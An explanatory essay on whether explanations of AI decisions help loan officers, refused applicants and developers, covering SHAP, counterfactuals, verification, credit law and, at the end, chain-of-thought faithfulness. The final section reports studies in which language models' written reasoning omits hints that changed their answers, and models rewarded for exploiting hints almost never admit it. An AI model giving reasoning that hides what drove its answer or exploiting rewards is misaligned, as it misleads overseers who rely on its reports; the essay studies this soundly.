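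Haag could not test whether the effect of explanations depends on the accuracy of the AI, because too few studies reported what he needed. This matters because, as the worked example shows, the same explanations can produce gains with one AI and losses with another, which would partly cancel out in an average. He also could not test whether the effect depends on the quality of the explanations. Defenders of explanation algorithms could therefore object that the experiments show only that poor explanations don't help. The objection is fair, since popular methods can often mislead even when nobody intends it. But if current explanations are poor, a bank cannot cite the hoped-for benefits of better ones as a reason to trust the software it can buy now.

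Results vary widely between studies. In the 2024 analysis, chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation in how combinations of person and AI compared with the better of the two alone, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. Results are more uniform on the narrower question of what explanations add to AI advice. When Haag removed the five most unusual of his 68 estimates, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared, and the average rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. If explanations often had large effects that cancelled out, more of the variation should have remained. Explanations seem to have made little difference to accuracy, in either direction, in most of the settings researchers have tested.

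## When do explanations help the people who use them?

In most of the experiments, people who already had an AI's advice gained little accuracy from explanations of it. This is partly because SHAP and LIME compute an explanation by running the model on versions of the loan application, so the explanation contains no new facts about the applicant. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction cannot help a perfect reasoner who has both. Such an explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the information they already have.

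### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

The perfect reasoner in the proof sees an application x and the model's prediction ŷ. She knows how likely repayment is for every possible combination of the two, and she always chooses the action with the best expected result. Write R for the average result she achieves with given information, and z for the explanation. Guo and colleagues show that

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

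The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without learning anything more about the true state of the world, then A is worth at least as much as B in any decision. Anyone who has x and ŷ can produce z by running the explanation algorithm, and anyone who has all three can simply discard z. Having x and ŷ is therefore worth the same as having all three.

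By the same argument, the prediction is also worthless to a perfect reasoner who has all the model's inputs. Because she would already know the true chance of repayment for every application, a bank that employed her wouldn't need a model. So the theorem is no reason to give up on explanations, but it does mean that anyone who claims an explanation helps should be able to say what people fail to do without it.

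Guo and colleagues describe two failures that explanations might help with. A loan officer who skims a long application gets only a rough idea of what is in it, and a short list of important features may be easier to use than the full application. Another officer may understand the facts but choose badly because she is short of time. She can compare the listed features with her own view of what matters, and use how well they match to estimate whether the prediction is right. Someone who knows nothing about lending can't do this, because she has nothing to compare the list with. She would need an explanation that directly includes the probability that the prediction is correct.

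### How much there is to gain

Guo and colleagues propose three measures of an explanation's value, which we can calculate for an invented bank. As before, the bank earns £300 on a loan that is repaid and loses £700 on a default. Suppose half its applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 55% chance. Officers who see the applications and the model's scores, but no explanations, approve 90% of the safer half and 30% of the riskier half.

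| | Average profit per applicant |
|---|---|
| Lending to everyone, without reading applications | £50 |
| Following the officers' verdicts | £90 |
| A perfect reasoner who reads the applications | £125 |

The theoretic value of an explanation is the £75 difference between the top and bottom rows, which is the most that any explanation could add. The human-complementary value is the £35 that the officers currently miss. The behavioural value is the improvement measured in a randomised experiment when officers get explanations. If their profit rose to £104, the explanations would have added £14 of the missing £35.

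In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating the first two values before running any experiment. If the theoretic value were only £2, even an excellent explanation would have almost no effect, and a researcher could wrongly blame the explanation when the problem was a badly chosen task.

Guo and colleagues applied the measures to public hospital records and chest X-rays. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy for a patient who may have a heart problem. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the problem and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Because no two X-rays are identical, a perfect reasoner could get the maximum score by memorising each one's outcome, so Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases to prevent this. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the score a doctor could get without looking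 at individual patients.

Guo and colleagues then asked how much of this a perfect reasoner could get from the explanation alone. It would gain more from similar past cases than from LIME or SHAP, but far less than 0.12 from any kind of explanation. Most of the possible benefit would have to come from explanations that help the doctor see more in the X-ray. No doctors took part in the study. The researchers inferred the human decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiology reports, so the example shows that improvement is possible, but not that any explanation achieves it.

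They also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In the sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations contained little information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Explanations helped more in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people find hard. Highlighting the important words with heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

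But heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so at least some of the improvement must have come from something else. People may have read more carefully, or deferred more to a system that was better at the task than they were. The measures can show that a task leaves room for improvement, but not that the content of the explanation caused the improvement.

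Guo and colleagues' other test was on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model using its internal activations. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to read a text and its continuation and judge which of the two models had written the continuation. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. Each explanation showed one to five of the most important features, with a description of each in words.

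Three features were enough to give a perfect reasoner almost all the useful information. But accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, and it rose by only 2 percentage points with three and 4 with five, so most of the available information went unused. The language model Qwen3-14B both wrote the descriptions and made the simulated human decisions, so the test is weak evidence of how well a human auditor would do. The theorem also may not cover this use, because activations depend on which model is running, and an auditor who has only the text and its continuation can't compute them.

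All three measures also depend on how one scores a decision. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI that rejects a loan applicant, with the explanation that he has less job security as a trans person. The loan officer approves him because of that explanation. If the score is expected profit, the explanation has made her decision worse, though she may reasonably think it made her decision better. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated decision problem leaves out something that matters.

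### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says whether a path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

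For many problems, finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick. An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful for them. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who labels 80% of images correctly on her own can accept the AI's correct labels and do the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

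Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. If the AI's path crosses a wall, the user knows the explanation is wrong, but another path may exist, so the user still has to search. If the maze has three exits and the user must find the nearest, a path to one exit isn't enough. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each one.

Whether an explanation helps the reader verify the AI's answer matters more than its format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer without reading further. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible.

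Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five where they judged that the explanations did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 results showed the same benefit, and in those three it also appeared when people saw just the AI's answers and confidence figures. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after publication, so the known outcomes could have influenced their judgments. The five successes also involve mazes and questions with definite answers, which differ from loan decisions and diagnoses in more than how easily answers can be verified.

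No explanation lets a loan officer verify today that an applicant will default next year. Fok and Weld think such cases also make the usual definition of appropriate reliance a poor standard. Two applicants might have identical files and get identical advice, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, the officer should have followed it for only one of them, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her by whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the model's advice, given what she knew at the time.

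On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A path through the maze is just as good if the AI found the answer by another method and drew the path afterwards. This holds only when the reader can check the answer. If she can't, and has to judge it by the reasons given, an unfaithful explanation can mislead her.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone verify the model's answer. For example, a note that the model performs poorly on self-employed applicants doesn't show whether this applicant will repay, but it might lead the loan officer to give more weight to what she learned in the interview. Fok and Weld partly allow for this. In one of their examples, an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, which gives the doctor good reason to ignore the diagnosis. They think such obvious signs of error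 are rare, because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons. It can also be right for bad reasons, in which case the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. Verification seems to be the most dependable way for explanations to help, but not the only way.

### What a check costs

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice people make by weighing effort against reward.

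Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each error wastes 10 minutes of the user's time (the figures are invented). A check that catches and corrects every error saves her an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes per answer. If checking takes 3 minutes, she does better to skip it and accept the occasional error. If an explanation cuts the checking time to 1 minute, checking becomes worthwhile. The table shows what happens when the stakes or the AI's error rate change.

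| AI's error rate | Cost of an error | Value of checking | Check costing 3 | Check costing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | Skip | Do |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | Do | Do |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | Skip | Skip |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight of a very accurate AI. Each check takes more effort than it is worth, so the user stops checking and misses the rare errors. The table also assumes that checking catches every error. If reading the explanation reveals only half of them, the value of checking in the top row falls to 1, and even the low-effort check is barely worth doing.

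This could explain why many experiments found no benefit. In one task Bansal and colleagues used, people had to read a passage to answer a question. Reading the AI's written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation didn't make the AI's answer any easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations on easy mazes, but less often with explanations on harder ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger bonus for correct answers. In a final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation clearer.

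These experiments are strong evidence that the effort of checking an answer matters, because the researchers varied it deliberately and people responded as predicted. They are weaker evidence about other tasks, because a maze is close to ideal for checking answers. Even if SHAP charts were easier to read, a loan officer couldn't use them to check whether someone will repay.

### Making people think first

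A designer can make checks harder to avoid instead of making them easier. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some got a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make a decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Those who decided first could then revise their answer. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to interrupt snap judgements.

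These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People also liked and trusted the most effective designs least. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people follow right suggestions less often. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can lower performance.

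Deciding first isn't enough. People in the used-car experiment did so and still changed their decisions for the worse more often than for the better, perhaps because they couldn't find out a car's true price.

### Evidence and confidence figures

A user who can see the evidence for a model's answer may not need an explanation of the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain.

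| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither type of explanation made a statistically significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and people named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. Those who trusted the AI less used the documents more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

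The explanations seem to have saved some people from reading everything, without clearly making their decisions worse. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Warren and colleagues also put the documents one click away and told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. Checking evidence takes effort, like any other check, and in earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links.

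A confidence figure is even quicker to read, taking only a second. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) asked 112 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $100,000. After a first guess, everyone saw the prediction of a model that was right about 75% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the model's confidence. A third saw both, along with how often the model correctly identified high and low earners, and a fourth saw all of this plus SHAP charts.

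When people saw the model's confidence figure, their answers were more accurate than both their own first guesses and the model's predictions. Adding SHAP charts did not improve accuracy further. Most of the improvement came when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was high. A confidence figure should help in such cases, provided that the model is right more often when its confidence is higher. When the person and the model both had high confidence, people shown SHAP charts did slightly worse after seeing the advice.

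The SHAP charts did help people understand the model. Those who saw them were better at naming its most important features, predicting its output for a new person and saying what change would reverse it. The comparison was somewhat biased in the charts' favor, because only people in the SHAP group had to pass a short test on reading explanations before they could take part. The groups were also small. Still, the result fits with what SHAP computes, which is information about the model, although a loan officer mostly wants to know about the applicant.

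### Developers and scientists

Developers want to know about the model itself, so explanations should suit them better. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to people deciding individual cases, and think explanations may be more useful for debugging, audits and discovery. A developer can justify spending a week on one suspicious pattern, because correcting it changes the model's output for everyone. She can also test what an explanation suggests.

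The best-known successes are the asthma rule, which researchers read directly from the model, and the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. In both cases the fault was something people could recognise once they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the person looking doesn't know what the fault is. They planted misleading signals in training images, so that they could be certain the resulting models relied on them. Then they examined the models with three kinds of explanation:

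- feature attributions, including heat maps
- concept activation, which measures how much a model responds to a concept that a person has named, such as stripes
- rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output

None of the explanation methods tested was effective at revealing an unknown signal, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can highlight the background, but it can't show that the blur is what matters. With concept activation, someone has to think of blur before they can test for it. Feature attributions also suggested that models relied on the planted signals when they did not. A developer who trusted them could waste time on faults that don't exist and miss the real one.

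*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown signals, and finds that some may be effective. Even if that is right, a good score would show only that the explanations contain traces of the fault. A developer would still have to notice those traces, and in the sparse autoencoder test much of the information in the explanations went unused.

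Success in debugging is also hard to define. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring the repaired model's accuracy on test data. This is sensible for many faults, but not for the asthma rule, which matched the test data. The measure has to reflect what the model will be used for.

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they use explanations to look for discoveries. Fok and Weld suggest that if a model does much better than experts, and its explanations convey the patterns it has learned, experts could learn those patterns themselves. But they could also learn false ones, such as that asthma protects people from pneumonia. An explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but the scientist needs other evidence, ideally an experiment, to find out whether the hypothesis is true outside the data.

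### Where a loan officer could use an explanation

Explanations are most likely to help when users can check the answer, and when checking it with the explanation takes much less effort than working it out alone. Users also need to know enough to recognise a mistake and have enough at stake to look for one. The maze experiments directly support the conditions about effort and stakes. The evidence that answers must be checkable is less certain, because it comes mainly from comparing different studies.

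A loan officer deciding whether someone will default is in a poor position by these standards, and a reliable confidence figure would probably help her more than a list of how much each feature contributed. But she can check the facts that went into the forecast. If SHAP shows that two missed payments lowered the score more than anything else, she can open the payment records and see whether the man missed them or a clerk entered them in the wrong file. That takes a few minutes, while checking every entry in a long application might take an hour. This works only if the explanation picks out the right entry, and none of these experiments tested this way of using explanations.

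## Do explanations help the people a decision is about?

The man the bank refused has different questions from the loan officer. He wants to know whether the refusal was right, how he could challenge it, and what he should change before he applies again. The officer can open the payment records or ask a colleague about the model, but the applicant sees only what the bank sends him, and the bank would rather he didn't challenge the refusal.

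### When the bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. Developers debugging their own model are using explanations cooperatively, since a misleading explanation would only hurt them. When a bank explains a refusal to an applicant, the situation is adversarial because their interests are opposed. The applicant might use the explanation against the bank, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that he can't contest.

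Bordt and colleagues think the hope that explanations build trust rests on an analogy with people. We come to trust an expert whose explanations hold up over many dealings, and she has a reason to be honest because she would later lose that trust if she gave a false explanation. This works only if we can test what she says and will deal with her again. Someone who gets a single letter from a bank usually can't test it and may never deal with the bank again.

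The bank wouldn't have to lie. Attribution methods often disagree about the same decision, and no mathematical fact makes one of them correct. Bordt and colleagues list four choices that shape an explanation, all of which the bank makes: the algorithm, its settings, the model, and the group of people the algorithm compares the applicant with.

Tests on small public datasets illustrate the problem. In one, researchers trained a model to predict from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained a single prediction with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. In another test, two models of diabetes made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently depending on which model had made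 it. A bank with two equally good models could therefore keep the one with the more convenient explanations. The paper's charts cover only a few people from each dataset, and the methods partly agree for some of them, so the tests show that a bank has some choice of explanation but don't measure how much.

The choice of comparison group is the hardest to notice. Suppose a simple model starts every applicant at 0.85, subtracts 0.20 for living in a certain district and subtracts 0.10 for earning less than £35,000. The man scores 0.55. Half of all applicants live in the district, and 40% earn less than £35,000, both inside the district and outside it (the figures are invented). SHAP then gives these shares:

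| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants from his district |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Share of the district | −0.10 | 0 |
| Share of income | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| His score | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both columns are correct, and the bank could defend the second by saying it compares him with people like himself. But the second column lists only his income, and a higher income would have raised his score to just 0.65, below the bank's cutoff of 0.70. He would have scored 0.75 outside the district and got the loan.

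Researchers have also designed models to give innocuous explanations, but Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can get the explanations it wants through ordinary, defensible choices.

The interests of the two sides partly overlap. A bank makes money from people who repay, so it wants promising applicants to reapply with stronger applications. It has less reason to be frank about anything an applicant could use against it in court. A regulator could remove some of the bank's freedom by prescribing the explanation algorithm, its settings and the comparison group in advance. Like an accounting rule, the prescribed method wouldn't have to be the only right one. But the bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outsider could show that one accurate model was a less proper choice than another.

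They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate in this way, but know of no research that tests them when the parties have opposed interests.

### What the law asks for

Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but in a case about a phone contract, the European Union's highest court has since ruled that the regulation does contain one.

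A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Its main purpose is to let people give their side and contest the decision, so the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that they can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is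 a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated.

A bare list of SHAP values would probably fail this test. Few applicants would find "income: −0.15" easier to understand than a formula, and the number doesn't describe a procedure. The bank could put the largest shares into words, which would tell the man something about which data counted, but it would have to avoid the conditional version of SHAP, which can assign a share to data that the model never used. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an account of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, although "how far" may require more than one example.

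Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right doesn't cover, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses on the Act's main list of high-risk systems, which, according to the law firm COBALT, includes recruitment and creditworthiness checks.

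Feature attributions can't provide the first of these, because the man can't learn from them whether the officer could overrule the model, or whether she ever does. They could help with the second if they were faithful, but the main elements of a refusal also include the bank's threshold.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the law amending it, known as the Omnibus, leaves Article 86 unchanged. But the Omnibus postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. The right seems to be in force, but it depends on a category that is not, so a refused applicant probably can't count on it before that date. He may have to wait longer if the bank's system is already in use by then, since the Act will apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly. Public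 authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems' designs don't change.

American law has a narrower requirement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give applicants they refuse a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, said in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this applies even when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons accurately.

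The CFPB withdrew this guidance and 66 other documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This did not repeal the duty, because the guidance only interpreted the Act and the regulation under it. The National Consumer Law Center advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires notices from others who turn people down because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024).

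Attributions come closest to meeting the American requirement. A score is not a reason, but a lender can turn the most negative shares into statements such as "two missed payments". The accuracy of these statements depends on the attribution method. In the district example, a bank that used the second column would give the man's income as the reason for refusing him, when the decision depended on where he lived.

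### Advice on what to change

A counterfactual explanation seems to suit the applicant better, because it gives him something to aim for. In the original loan example, the bank tells him that it would have lent to him if his income had been £45,000. Suppose he takes the advice and two years later earns exactly that.

By then the bank may have a new model. Suppose the old one added 0.01 to his score for every extra £1,000 of income, so that earning £45,000 would have raised his score from 0.55 to exactly 0.70. The bank retrains the model on recent data, and the new version adds only 0.008. It still gives him 0.55 at his old income, but at £45,000 he scores 0.67 and the bank refuses him again. He now needs £48,750. The advice was fragile because the smallest sufficient change takes him only just to the threshold, where even a slight change in the model can get him refused.

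Bordt and colleagues ran a related test on German credit records, which describe each borrower by 20 features. They trained two types of model on the same records, one 76% accurate and the other 74%, and generated a range of counterfactuals for a typical person whom both models treated alike. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that changed the first model's decision also changed the second's. This was one simple experiment, and a bank that retrains the same type of model might change its decisions less, or more if the economy has changed since.

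The bank could make the advice dependable by promising to lend to him at £45,000 if he reapplies within two years and nothing else in his file has got worse. The bank would then bear the risk of the model changing, and would sometimes lend to people its newer model would refuse.

Other advice fails because people can't follow it. The man can't become younger, and few people can raise their pay by half. Someone can instruct an algorithm to leave out changes to age or race, but it has no information about which of the remaining changes are realistic for him. It also holds every other feature constant, although changing one can change others. He might reach £45,000 only by moving to another employer, and he would then lose the eight years of service that had counted in his favour.

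Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German data, and an applicant who saw a varied selection could pick the change that was easiest for him. But with so many to choose from, a bank with something to hide could send him the counterfactual about income and withhold the one about his postcode. The choice of model can also determine what sort of advice exists. In a breast cancer dataset, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, and another with similarly low error had none.

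No explanation algorithm can recommend changing something that isn't in the model's data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a disease caused by smoking. If the data include age but not smoking, an explanation might point to the patient's age, but it couldn't recommend quitting smoking, the one thing the patient could do about the disease.

### Something to contest

Defenders of explanations can reply that a refused applicant is better off with an imperfect explanation than with none. If the bank cites two missed payments that he in fact made on time, he knows what to dispute. The Court of Justice notes that a different part of Article 15 already entitles people to see their data and check that they are correct, but an explanation could help him find which data to check.

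CK's case is some evidence for this reply. The account she received was poor, but it described her credit as very good. That contradicted the refusal, because someone with very good credit should be able to afford €10 a month. The administrative court in Vienna took this as a clear sign that the information was false. The Court of Justice then held that she was entitled to an explanation of any difference between the real profiling and what the company had told her. She could not have pointed to a contradiction if the company had told her nothing.

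The case also shows how long and difficult contesting a decision can be, and few people would go through this over a phone contract. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the company supplied no further information, and the authority responsible for enforcement decided that it had done enough. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the first judgment, and left the judges in Vienna to work out what the company must now disclose.

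CK could also see that something was wrong only because the explanation didn't fit the decision. If the company had given a false explanation that did fit, with a low score and a plausible reason, she would have had no way to tell. To let her check, an expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

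The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. When a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Review by a judge partly answers Bordt and colleagues, since the judge could compare the explanation with the system itself, but it helps only applicants whose cases reach a judge.

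One person's success in court can't show how often explanations help people overturn bad decisions. To find out, researchers would have to compare appeals by people who received explanations with appeals by similar people who didn't. They would also have to count the people who read a plausible explanation and gave up a case they could have won. Bordt and colleagues think the worst outcome is for an explanation to wrongly convince people that a decision was justified or objective.

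### Testing for discrimination directly

A man who suspects discrimination faces a further problem, because the evidence lies mostly in how the bank treats other people. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are the wrong tool for detecting discrimination, even for an official examiner. To confirm that the bank's explanations have anything to do with its model, the examiner must be able to run the model on cases of her choice. But if she can do that, she can test the model's decisions for discrimination without the bank's explanations.

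Two common tests compare groups in different ways. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Here are invented figures for a model that doesn't use race, so that the marginal version of SHAP would give race a share of zero for every applicant:

| | Group A | Group B |
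|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 (80%) | 550 (55%) |
| Would repay | 800 | 700 |
| Would repay and approved | 720 (90%) | 490 (70%) |

The model fails the first test by 25 percentage points and the second by 20. A model can also pass one test and fail the other. If the bank approved 90% of the good payers in Group B too, it would pass the second test but still approve only 69% of that group overall. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters for lending, because neither the tests nor an explanation algorithm can settle that. An explanation algorithm also would not have revealed either gap.

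The second test is harder to run because it requires knowing who would repay, and a bank never learns this about the people it refuses. Neither gap proves that the bank broke the law, since the bank may have a legitimate reason for the rule that produced the gap. Bordt and colleagues say researchers still have to work out which legal questions an examiner can settle by running a model.

An examiner may still want explanations to help her decide what to test, but she should compute them herself. Bordt and colleagues stress that she, not the bank, should design the tests. They don't expect a bank to volunteer an explanation that exposes its discrimination. With full access to the source code, she could rule out tampering with the explanation software, but she couldn't prove that the bank's settings were wrong.

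A group test can't show whether the man's own refusal was justified. The model might treat both groups equally but have refused him because of a clerk's error, or it might discriminate in general even though his refusal was sound. To challenge the refusal, he needs to know what in his file counted against him, and he could learn that from an accurate explanation.

He also can't run a group test, because he has neither the model nor other people's applications. The bank has both, but it may not know the race of its applicants, and European law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The Omnibus relaxes this restriction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations that build or use any AI system may now process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be insufficient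 for the task, and the organisations must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The new article expressly creates no obligation to check systems outside the high-risk category for bias, and none for organisations that only use a high-risk system built by someone else.

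## Are language models that explain their own answers different?

Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The bank gives it the man's application and asks it to reason in writing before recommending whether to lend. The model writes that two missed payments outweigh eight years with one employer, and recommends refusing the loan. The man would find this reasoning easier to understand than a list of SHAP values, and it comes from the model itself rather than a separate explanation algorithm. But it may still not describe what produced the recommendation.

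### How written reasoning can affect an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a likely next token from all the text so far, adds it to the text and repeats. If the model writes reasoning before its answer, that reasoning, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. Changing the reasoning can therefore change the answer. An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't affect that answer, just as SHAP values can't affect a credit score, because both are produced afterwards.

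Language models can't solve some problems without writing out intermediate steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that information passes through a network's layers in one direction, so a late layer can send a result back to an early layer only through a written token. If a problem requires a long enough series of dependent steps, the model must therefore use the text as working memory. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only because training has made it likely to, and it could have reached the same answer without doing so. Judging a short loan application may well be one of these easier problems.

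Even when the text affects the answer, it may leave out other things that do. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model makes many calculations in parallel, while a text can describe only one series of steps. They cite research on how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described only the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying.

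Sometimes the written steps contain an error that the answer doesn't. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct length, 13, to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. Something other than the written steps must have produced the 13.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test for omissions by adding something to the input that might change the model's answer. The bank, for example, could add a note to the man's file saying that another officer has already refused him. If the model recommends lending without the note and refusing with it, the note probably changed the recommendation. The bank can then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the note.

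Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023. They gave the models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, which led the models to favour that position on the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

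Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default, using rewards for correct final answers. Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding models for exploiting hints during training made them use the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

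These figures come from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who repeated the test on 12 models with published weights. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

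| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint, reordering the answer options, changed too few answers to compare. The first two hints in the table most resemble what a loan file might contain, since banks keep records of earlier decisions and officers' opinions.

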